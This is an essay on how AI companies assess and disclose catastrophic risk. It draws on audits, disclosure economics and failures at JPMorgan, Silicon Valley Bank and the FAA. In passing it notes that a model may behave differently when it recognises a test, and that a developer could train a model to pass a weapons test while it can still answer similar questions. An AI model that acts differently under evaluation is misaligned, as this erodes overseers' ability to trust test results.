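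METR could freely publish the overall conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

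Anthropic's reason is serious, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help less careful rivals do the same. But those details are also trade secrets, and an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more. This was also a change from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said then that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Closer access seems to give reviewers better evidence, but more of that evidence may be too sensitive to publish. The public then has to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of the company's. That is an improvement if the reviewer is competent and independent, but other experts still cannot check the reasoning.

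### Proposals for stronger checks

The easiest reform would be for companies to define the words they use for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, uses "very unlikely" for a chance of 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0–1%. AI companies would need a finer scale, because the IPCC's lowest category includes both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. A regulator could require every developer to use the same scale, so that "low" meant the same thing at OpenAI as at Anthropic.

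False precision is a concern here too, since staff may be unable to tell a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. If so, a company could choose a range of several categories, such as "somewhere between very low and moderate".

An independent audit would check the quality of the estimates as well as their wording. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the law require large developers to hire a qualified evaluator, who would see unredacted reports, test the best models and publish a review. To stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones to developers. A common fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was assessing. METR's access to Anthropic currently depends on the company's consent.

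Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors can check accounts against established standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor would have to rely on opaque judgement, much as the company does. Cotra still thinks outside evaluators could be valuable, but wants the evidence about risk to be public so that researchers can develop standards.

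METR's work on the February report suggests that auditors can be useful before those standards exist. An auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI risk to notice a missing survey answer, or that "under 50%" is a poor basis for "very low". But whether Opus 4.6 could dramatically accelerate research was a harder question, and METR had to use its own judgement. Early audits would probably be better at exposing bad arguments than at certifying that a model was safe.

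Legal protection for candid estimates would address companies' fear that their own figures will be used against them in court. SB 53 offers a little protection by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, but only from the state's rule on misleading statements. The family of someone killed in an AI-assisted attack could still show a jury the company's estimate. A broader rule could resemble the one for American air crashes, which bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence.

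Keeping a company's own risk estimate out of court might exclude the best proof that it knew about a danger. A company that had knowingly accepted a 5% risk might then look no worse than one that had honestly believed the risk was tiny. A safe harbour like Viscusi's, open only to companies that keep to a stated limit, would reduce this problem, especially if an independent reviewer also had to find the estimate reasonable. Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, would give companies no immunity or safe harbour under state law for complying with a federal regime.

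The most demanding reform would be for regulators to set the risk limit themselves, as they do for aircraft. But a regulator that could not measure the risk would have trouble enforcing the limit. It could begin by using the limit to judge its own rules instead of individual companies, as the American nuclear regulator does.

People also disagree about how much power such a regulator should have. One option in Anthropic's proposal is to let an agency fine a developer, or block its next models, if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation finds a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court, and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. These restrictions would protect companies from an arbitrary or politically motivated regulator. But if a company and its evaluator both called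 a risk "low", the agency could do nothing about the risk itself, even if its own experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. The proposal does not define "significant" as a probability, so the company and the evaluator would still decide how much risk is too much.

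## Why do firms assess a risk and then fail to act on it?

A company could estimate a risk accurately, satisfy an outside auditor and still do nothing about it. An assessment makes people safer only if someone takes several further steps, and official inquiries into two banks and an airliner show how those steps go wrong.

### From estimate to remedy

Suppose engineers at a chemical plant find a corroded valve. The table follows their discovery through to a repair.

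| Step | At the plant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the risk | Engineers put the chance of a fatal leak at 1 in 2,000 a year. | They miss a danger, or managers press them for a lower figure. |
| Compare it with a limit | The limit is 1 in 10,000, so the plant is in breach. | No limit exists, or someone changes the limit or the way of measuring the risk. |
| Give someone authority to stop | The safety manager can shut the plant. | The safety manager can only advise, or answers to someone whose bonus depends on output. |
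| Pay for the remedy | The company spends $3 million on a new valve and closes for two weeks. | The repair competes with projects that earn money, and managers postpone it. |
| Check that it worked | Engineers test the valve and estimate the risk again. | Managers record the job as finished once they have paid for the valve. |

If each of the five steps independently went right 90% of the time, all five would go right about 59% of the time. A perfect risk estimate would raise that to only about 66%, because the other four steps could still fail.

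The steps often fail together because the same incentives affect all of them. Closing the plant costs money today, while the leak probably won't happen while the current manager is in the job. If the risk is 1 in 100 a year, a manager who ignores it for three years has a 97% chance of seeing no accident, and will have better financial results than a cautious colleague. Each quiet year also makes the engineers' warning look exaggerated, even though most years would be quiet if their estimate were right.

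### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 a small group of JPMorgan traders in London lost at least $6.2 billion trading derivatives whose value depended on whether companies would default on their debts. They worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened. Its title refers to one of the traders, nicknamed the London Whale for the size of his positions.

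One of the office's limits was $95 million of value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012 the office exceeded that limit and pushed the whole bank above its own limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new value-at-risk model for the office, and the office's reported figure fell from $132 million to $66 million.

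The traders added to their positions instead of halving them, and the face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter.

An analyst in the traders' own office at JPMorgan developed the new risk model. Staff entered data into its spreadsheets by hand, and it contained calculation errors. JPMorgan abandoned the model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The old model might have exaggerated the risk, which would have been a good reason to replace it.

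The office had many other warnings. From January to April it breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. Another of the bank's measures estimated losses over a year at $6.3 billion, a figure that a senior risk manager in the office dismissed as "garbage". The actual loss was very close to that estimate, though one close match does not prove that the measure was reliable.

Senior people at JPMorgan therefore knew about the breaches and had the power to stop the trading. Instead, they raised one limit, accepted a model that brought the office back under another, and let the portfolio grow until the head of the office halted trading in late March. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had also received reports of the breaches and the new model but did not follow up on them.

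### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank took large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, these bonds lose value because investors can buy new ones that pay more. The bank had limits on its exposure to this risk, and the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 found that it had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits at the bank.

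In a hypothetical example, a bank has $100 billion of bonds and owes depositors $90 billion, leaving $10 billion for shareholders. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose $5 billion. The bank also gains from paying depositors less than the new market rate, and it gains more the longer they stay. If staff estimate this gain at $1.5 billion, shareholders lose $3.5 billion, or 35% of their stake. If staff assume depositors will stay longer and estimate the gain at $3.5 billion, shareholders lose only 15%. If the bank's limit is a 25% loss, changing the assumption brings it back within the limit without any change to the bonds it owns.

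Silicon Valley Bank also removed hedges that protected it against rising rates. The Federal Reserve concluded that managers were trying to maintain short-term profits. They had a reason to, since their bonuses depended on earnings and shareholder returns and not on any measure of risk. According to the Federal Reserve's account of its examiners' interviews, the board's pay committee knew that risk management was weak but decided against cutting bonuses because it feared that executives would leave.

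On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities and would book a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits. The authorities closed the bank on 10 March, and some staff received their cash bonuses for 2022 the same day.

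Managers knew about the breaches. The directors had set the measures of risk appetite themselves, but these did not show the danger clearly, and managers did not properly alert them to the bank's shortage of ready cash until November 2022. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, noted the breach of the interest-rate limit in an internal report in late 2021, but examiners kept rating the bank's handling of that risk as satisfactory and issued no formal finding about it until November 2022.

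When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings of all kinds, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to deal with its management problems, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. This account comes from the Federal Reserve's review of its own work, but its inspector general also investigated. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance telling supervisors to assess future risks as well as current financial indicators.

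In this case, almost every step after the first risk estimate failed. The bank changed how it measured the risk to meet the limit and gave up protection it already had, and its supervisors recorded problems faster than they got them fixed.

### The second 737 MAX crash

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. In early November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond.

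On 3 December FAA staff completed an analysis projecting that, if the directive stayed in place but nobody fixed the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. An FAA review board considered the analysis on 11 December. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the fleet only after that crash. The two crashes killed 346 people, FlightGlobal reported.

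The committee, whose Democratic majority staff wrote the report, described the projection as one fatal crash every two years. This is a little misleading because the average is for a fleet of 4,800, and fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service in early 2019. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The chance of another crash among 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July was therefore about 2.4%.

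That is still high for aviation. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the projection would amount to one crash per 29 million flight-hours, about 35 times the rate the FAA permits for a catastrophic failure when it certifies a new design.

The true risk may have been higher, because the analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. FAA guidance expects pilots to react within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to the problem in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. If 10 pilots in 100 had failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash before July would have been roughly 1 in 5, though one pilot's slow response can't establish a failure rate.

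The staff who prepared the projection and the board in Seattle knew about it. The committee could not find out who else did, because the FAA declined to say and withheld its internal messages. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, said he was not familiar with the details. Stephen Dickson, who led the FAA by the time of the hearings, told Congress that there was no acceptable number of accidents. But by allowing the flights to continue, the agency had in practice accepted some chance of an accident.

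The FAA played down the analysis in a written statement on the day of a committee hearing in December 2019, saying it had used the analysis to validate an earlier decision, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). An estimate is unlikely to have much effect if officials consult it mainly to confirm a decision they have already made.

Unlike the two banks, the FAA did respond to the risk. It warned pilots and wanted new software. Its failure was to let the aircraft keep flying before the fix was ready, although it had the authority to ground them. Its temporary remedy depended on pilots reacting as well as the analysis assumed. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes, so more passengers were exposed to the fault each month. In late November a Boeing official told pilots that the fix might take "maybe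 six weeks-ish", but it still wasn't ready when the second crash came 15 weeks later.

### Is a risk appetite only paperwork?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, thought the idea of risk appetite was itself partly to blame for failures like these. His essay *The risk management of nothing* (2009), a response to the financial crisis, attacks the usual picture of a company as a thermostat, in which the board sets a single target for risk and managers measure the actual risk and correct any difference.

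Power objects that a large organisation has no single risk appetite. Its traders, lawyers, risk officers and directors want different things, and the risk it takes depends on how they deal with one another. A risk appetite statement approved by the board may have little influence on that risk.

Power also argues that auditors and regulators need evidence they can check, so companies learn to produce signed policies, completed risk registers and records of meetings. Staff can work hard on these documents without discussing the most important dangers. Before 2008, banks with elaborate controls of this kind missed how losses at one institution would spread to others. Power wants boards to keep debating their risk appetite, as a question of values as well as numbers, and to include more people than those who write the policy.

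Silicon Valley Bank fits this description well. The Federal Reserve found that the bank's board often treated problems raised by supervisors as "a compliance exercise". JPMorgan fits less neatly, because its limits detected the growing risk hundreds of times, and the problem was how managers responded. Power's essay is also conceptual and does not test whether banks with formal risk appetites did worse than banks without them.

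Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) looked for that sort of evidence in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and gave each one a score, the risk management index, for how strong and independent its risk function was. A bank scored higher if

- it had a chief risk officer, who was a senior executive and among its five best-paid
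- that officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's
- the board committee overseeing risk met often and included an independent director with experience in finance.

Their main measure of extreme risk, or tail risk, was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days. A bank whose shares fell by an average of 8% on those days would have a higher tail risk than one whose shares fell by 5%.

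Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next, after allowing for differences such as size.

This is encouraging, but the study can't establish that powerful risk officers made the banks safer. A board that was already cautious might both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, whatever the officer did. The study could also understate the officers' effect, if banks that planned to take more risk hired stronger risk officers to oversee it. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture but not of one that changes. Share prices measure losses to investors, who may lose less than the public when a bank fails, or may expect a government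 rescue.

The study contradicts Power less than it seems to. Its index measures whether the person responsible for risk has the rank and pay to argue with people who make money. It does not cover whether the bank has a risk appetite statement or how good that statement is. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months from April 2022. But rank was not enough at JPMorgan, where the chief risk officer was one of the two people who approved the higher limit.

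### What a movable limit is worth

Even when managers can raise a risk limit, someone has to decide to do it. At JPMorgan, a breach went to two named executives, who had to approve an exception, and Senate investigators could later establish who had agreed to what and when. The House committee had much more trouble working out who at the FAA had accepted the risk of another crash.

Managers who change a measurement to get under a limit can also mislead people who see only the final figure. In April 2012 JPMorgan told investors that the office's average value at risk was $67 million but didn't mention that it had changed the model, so a reader would have concluded that the risk was stable. If the bank had published the results from both models, the gap between them would have been a warning.

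Companies sometimes need to change a limit or a model because the old one may be wrong, but it matters who can change it and under what conditions. A firm could leave the decision to people whose pay does not depend on the answer, and run the old and new models side by side for some months. If it was already in breach when someone proposed the new model, it could keep treating the old result as binding until an independent reviewer had approved the change. These rules would occasionally make a firm use a bad model for longer than necessary, but the resulting loss would usually be smaller than JPMorgan's.

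Temporary exceptions need limits, such as an expiry date and a cap on how much the danger can grow before then. The FAA, for example, could have let existing aircraft fly until July while stopping new deliveries, although that would not have protected passengers on the existing aircraft.

AI companies can avoid acting on an assessment in the same ways. A developer whose model exceeds a threshold on a hacking test can raise the threshold, switch to a harder test or decide that the result overstates what the model could do in practice. Any of these might be justified. California requires companies to publish material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, but a company can release the model before it publishes the change.

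## How could publication change what a firm does?

A published risk assessment can change a company's conduct only if it gives someone a reason to act. That person may be an outsider who can make the company lose money or staff, or a manager who had never seen the risk written down.

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies eighteen policies that make organisations publish facts about themselves, and describes the way these policies work as a cycle. The organisation publishes information, users understand it and change what they do, and the organisation notices and responds. In Los Angeles, for example, restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance. A diner who sees a C can eat elsewhere, and an owner who loses enough diners has a reason to clean the kitchen.

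Hygiene grades suit this cycle unusually well because diners see them when choosing a restaurant and understand them immediately. Other disclosures fail at one step or another. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the information in safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. Carmakers need three or four years to design a new model, so they can't respond quickly when buyers avoid cars that tend to roll over. American employers must give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but by then they have already made the decision. A system card published on the day of a model's release also comes too late to change the decision it describes, though it could still affect the next release.

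Users can also respond to disclosure in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, shoppers who read nutrition labels might switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease.

Firms sometimes act before anyone responds to the information they disclose. For example, a food company that expects bad publicity may change a recipe before the new label reaches the shops. A lack of visible public reaction therefore doesn't prove that a disclosure rule had no effect.

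### Who would put pressure on an AI company?

Ordinary customers will probably do little about catastrophic risk. A business that picks an AI model for its call centre cares about price and performance, and perhaps about whether the model will leak its data. Its choice of supplier barely changes the chance of an engineered pandemic, and a pandemic would hurt it whichever supplier it chose. Diners, by contrast, protect themselves when they avoid a dirty restaurant. A government with a large contract is a big enough customer to press for safeguards, and has a reason to.

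Investors can act faster, by selling their shares. A falling share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money and often reduces its managers' pay. But shareholders mainly care about dangers to their own investment, and some might welcome an alarming test result as evidence that the product is powerful.

Regulators and courts can force a company to change if the law gives them something to enforce. They may have more influence at some times than at others. Fung and colleagues observe that American banks pay little attention day to day to the data they publish on mortgage lending, but become highly sensitive to it when they want to merge, because regulators then review their record and community groups can object. An AI company might pay similar attention to what it publishes when bidding for a government contract.

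A company's own researchers are among the people best able to understand a risk report. They can argue with managers, refuse work or leave, and a published limit gives them something definite to cite. Leading AI researchers can usually change jobs easily, unlike many factory workers who read about hazardous chemicals. But many researchers own shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to want a release to go ahead.

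A developer that reads a competitor's risk assessment might copy a safeguard, or it might learn that the competitor accepts more risk and relax its own standards. Publication by competitors also matters to Anthropic's policy, because some of its promises to delay depend on how strong their safety arguments are, and Anthropic has to see those arguments before it can act on them.

Journalists can turn a long report into something the public will read, and some companies have promised to cut toxic pollution after bad publicity or embarrassing demonstrations. But journalists tend to report changes, so a rating that rises from "very low" to "low" makes a headline, while a risk that has been too high for years may not.

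### What managers learn by writing the report

Publication can also change what a firm does even if no outsider reads the report, because someone in the company first has to gather the information. Fung and colleagues report that when an American law made chief executives sign their companies' reports on toxic pollution, some executives said they were focusing on the total for the first time. Managers responsible for safety can also use a new disclosure rule to win support for changes they already wanted.

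A disclosure rule can make a board reconsider a decision without changing it. Fortune's *Do disclosure rules actually work* (2010) describes a survey that the accounting firm PwC ran after a new rule required American companies to explain why their leadership structure was appropriate. Ten per cent of respondents said the rule had made their board rethink its structure. Only 1% planned to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive soon, 2% planned to do so when they next hired a chief executive, and the other 7% planned no action. Some of those boards may have had good reasons to keep their existing structure.

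An AI company that had to state its residual risk might discover that nobody had estimated it. This benefit comes from having to make the estimate, so requiring a confidential report to a regulator could have the same effect.

### Why don't companies reveal everything already?

In theory, companies should publish even bad news if no law requires it, because silence looks worse. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this "unraveling" result, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

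Suppose five companies sell similar products, with yearly accident risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 10,000. If none publishes its risk, buyers assume each has the average risk of 3. The companies at 1 and 2 can then gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers assume an average of 4 for the rest, so the company at 3 publishes too. The average for the last two is 4.5, so the company at 4 publishes, and buyers can work out that the one company that hasn't published has the highest risk.

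The cost of publishing can stop this process early. Suppose publishing costs $1.2 million, and a company loses $1 million in sales for each extra 1 in 10,000 of risk that buyers assume. The companies with risks of 1 and 2 in 10,000 still publish. The company at 3 would gain only $1 million by correcting buyers' assumption that its risk is 4, so it stays silent, as do the two riskier companies.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result. Most of them fail for catastrophic AI risk.

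| Assumption | Does it hold for catastrophic AI risk? |
|---|---|
| Quality has one well-defined dimension | No. A model could be hard to misuse but still sabotage its users. |
| Sellers know their own quality and buyers don't | Partly. Developers know more than buyers, but can't estimate the risk reliably. |
| Disclosure costs nothing | No. It can reveal trade secrets, help attackers and give evidence to people who sue. |
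| Sellers don't react strategically to one another | No. A few large developers watch each other closely. |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Mostly not, because the benefit goes largely to other people. |
| Buyers all have the same preferences | No. A defence ministry and a games studio want different things. |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful. |
| Everyone knows the range of quality on the market | No. Nobody knows how dangerous the best and worst models are. |

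The most serious problem is that buyers have little reason to pay for lower risk to strangers. In the example, the safest company published because it would gain sales. Without that gain, it would have no reason to start the process.

Companies can also use uncertainty about the risk as an excuse for silence. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for game-theoretic work on what evaluations can establish. If an honest company might not know its own risk, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or doesn't know the risk.

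People also tend to be too trusting when others don't disclose information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the participants receiving the information were not suspicious enough when it was withheld, unless they had repeated feedback. People could not learn about catastrophic risks this way without unacceptable harm.

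Every firm in an industry may also prefer not to discuss a risk. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful, because the subject would put people off smoking altogether. An AI company that announced a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe might frighten customers away from AI in general, even if its rivals' risks were higher.

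Models of this kind, including those in Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), assume that sellers provide information buyers can verify. Risk appetite is harder to verify than test results because a risk threshold is partly a promise about future decisions. A reckless company could publish the same low threshold as a careful one, and outsiders might not discover the difference until the reckless one had to choose between keeping its promise and releasing a product.

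### When exposure changes the decision

Suppose a company that cares only about its average profit is deciding whether to spend $20 million on a safeguard. If the public finds out that the safeguard is missing, the company will lose $50 million in sales and contracts. Having the safeguard would prevent that entire loss.

| Chance that outsiders find out | Cost if they do | Expected cost of doing without | Cheaper choice |
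|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $5 million | Leave it out |
| 60% | $50 million | $30 million | Install it |
| 60% | $1 million fine only | $0.6 million | Leave it out |
| 100% | $1 million fine only | $1 million | Leave it out |

The company installs the safeguard when the chance of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure is more than $20 million. If exposure would cost $50 million, the chance must be above 40%. A disclosure rule that raised the chance from 10% to 60% would change the decision, but one that raised it to 30% would not. If journalists were already 60% likely to find out, the company would install the safeguard without the rule.

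California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation. If that fine were the only consequence, even certain exposure would not be enough. At a 60% chance of exposure, the fine would have to exceed about $33 million. Small fines can still be useful, because a finding that a company broke the law could itself cause the $50 million loss, and some managers obey the law whatever the penalty.

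This calculation leaves out harm to the public. The company would make the same choice whether the safeguard prevented an average of $500 million of damage to other people or only $2 million. Publication therefore gives companies a reason to deal with whatever would embarrass them most, which may not be what would hurt the most people.

A company can also pay to obscure its risks. If it spent $2 million on lawyers to write a vague report, and the report lowered the chance of exposure from 60% back to 10%, its expected cost would be $7 million, much less than the cost of the safeguard.

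### Vague warnings and better-looking numbers

A vague report can satisfy a disclosure rule without helping its readers. Even a clear warning may help less than hoped. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the size of the American population. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the person suggesting it wanted them to guess too high, or too low. Others read that the suggestion was random, or saw only a standard warning that its source might have wanted to push them one way or the other.

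The students' own answers shifted strongly towards the suggested answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. Similarly, if an AI company calls a risk "very low" and adds a paragraph about uncertainty, readers may still think of the risk as very low.

Companies can also improve the published figure without improving what it is supposed to measure. Fung and colleagues describe research suggesting that some polluters achieved "paper reductions" by changing their definitions or estimation methods. Hospitals that publish death rates can lower them by avoiding the sickest patients. An AI developer could train its model to refuse the questions in a well-known weapons test while leaving it able to answer similar ones. It could also move staff from a danger it doesn't report on to one it does, which would make its report look better but might increase total risk.

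### Less searching for bad news

A duty to publish findings can discourage a company from looking for them. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to disclose every result.

Suppose a $1 million test has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cost an AI company $10 million. If the company can fix the flaw quietly, the test saves it $2 million on average, so it runs the test. If it has to announce the flaw and loses $8 million from the publicity, a discovery saves it only $2 million. The average saving falls to $0.4 million, less than the test costs, so the company doesn't run it. Any flaw then stays in the product, and the company can truthfully report that it knows of none.

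*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar trade-off for outside assessors who work inside AI companies. Developers may be more willing to let them in if the public hears nothing, not even that an assessment took place. A compromise considered in the paper would give developers a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but would not let them remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lawmakers could also require the tests themselves, so that a company could not avoid unfavourable results by not testing.

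### Can disclosure make people behave worse?

Disclosure might make a company feel free to take more risk, since it has warned everyone. The best-known evidence for such an effect concerns individuals with a conflict of interest, not companies with dangerous products.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked 147 students to play a game in which some guessed the value of the coins in six jars and others advised them. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave written advice. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others earned more when the guesses were too high. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to some estimators but not to others. The jars held an average of $18.16.

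| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Estimators discounted the advice a little more, but not enough to make up for this. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because the remaining exaggeration offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were more scattered, so the typical error was larger. The apparent effect of disclosure on what either side earned could more easily be due to chance.

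Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned.

The effect on advisers appeared again in a game about house prices. Cain reports that advisers suggested an average of about $236,000 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. The houses had sold for $175,000 to $200,000. In 2019 the psychologist Sunita Sah repeated the main experiment from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), also about house prices, and again found more biased advice after disclosure. Sah found little or no effect on the guesses of the people who received the advice.

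Other tests had different results. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosure, and disclosure made no difference overall. Experiments by Koch and Schmidt suggest that disclosure reduces bias when advisers can gain or lose a reputation. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure also reduced bias when investors could punish bad advice. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again with advisers who had a reputation to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse and might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

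Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the favourable experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers knew the true value within a narrow range, so advice outside it was plainly dishonest. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an investor who chose to punish bad advice always succeeded. By contrast, a doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it, and a patient who gets worse can't easily tell whether the advice was biased.

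The situation of AI companies resembles both sets of experiments. They have reputations, and many outsiders read what they publish. But when a company calls a risk of catastrophe "low" and no catastrophe happens that year, nobody can tell whether it was right. Self-serving judgement is much harder when the company makes a specific prediction about how often attackers will get past its filters, because outsiders can count the failures.

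## Did safety and environmental disclosure change what firms do?

In several industries it did. When governments made companies publish their injuries, legal violations or pollution, studies with a reasonable comparison group found improvements of about 8% to 73%. But a well-known fall in food poisoning after restaurants posted hygiene grades probably had another cause, and publishing hospitals' death rates seems to have harmed some very sick patients. The closest precedent for publishing the risk of an AI catastrophe is an American law that made chemical plants describe their worst possible accidents. Nobody knows whether publishing those descriptions would have made the plants safer, partly because the government soon restricted access to them.

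A fall in accidents after a disclosure rule proves little, since accidents may already have been falling. Researchers compare the firms covered by the rule with similar firms that are not. If injuries fall by 20% at mines that must publish and by 8% at mines that need not, publication might explain the difference of 12 percentage points, provided that nothing else affected only the first group. Most of the disagreements below are about whether something else did.

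### Putting mine-safety records in financial reports

American mines' safety records were public long before 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include them in their financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. Because the rule revealed almost nothing new, the comparison shows the effect of making companies report already public information to their investors.

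The SEC-registered owners' mines improved more. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that an earlier version of the study, covering 151 such owners, found that citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to other mines, and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, which is some evidence that the improvement was real, because a mine that had only changed its paperwork would have no reason to produce less per worker.

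Investors reacted to the reports. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, another early version, reports that a company's value fell by 0.39% on average when it disclosed that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines. That is about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. Christensen and colleagues think investors' greater awareness of safety is a likely explanation for the improvement.

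The main weakness is that owners registered with the SEC differ from other owners, and something besides the new reports might have affected them more. In April 2010, three months before the act became law, an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia at Upper Big Branch, a mine owned by the listed company Massey Energy. If the disaster made inspectors or directors more worried about large listed owners in particular, some of the improvement would have happened without the new reports.

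### Shaming one employer to change its neighbours

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, standardised its use of press releases. Its regional offices would announce a workplace's violations to local newspapers and the trade press whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000 or, in some regions, $45,000. That spring, before the change, OSHA had fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release listing faults such as missing guardrails. The local paper ran the story the same day.

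Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how this publicity affected other employers. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA normally publicised only the first. If nearby employers behave better after the larger fine than after the smaller one, publicity is the likely reason. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers could not easily plan around it.

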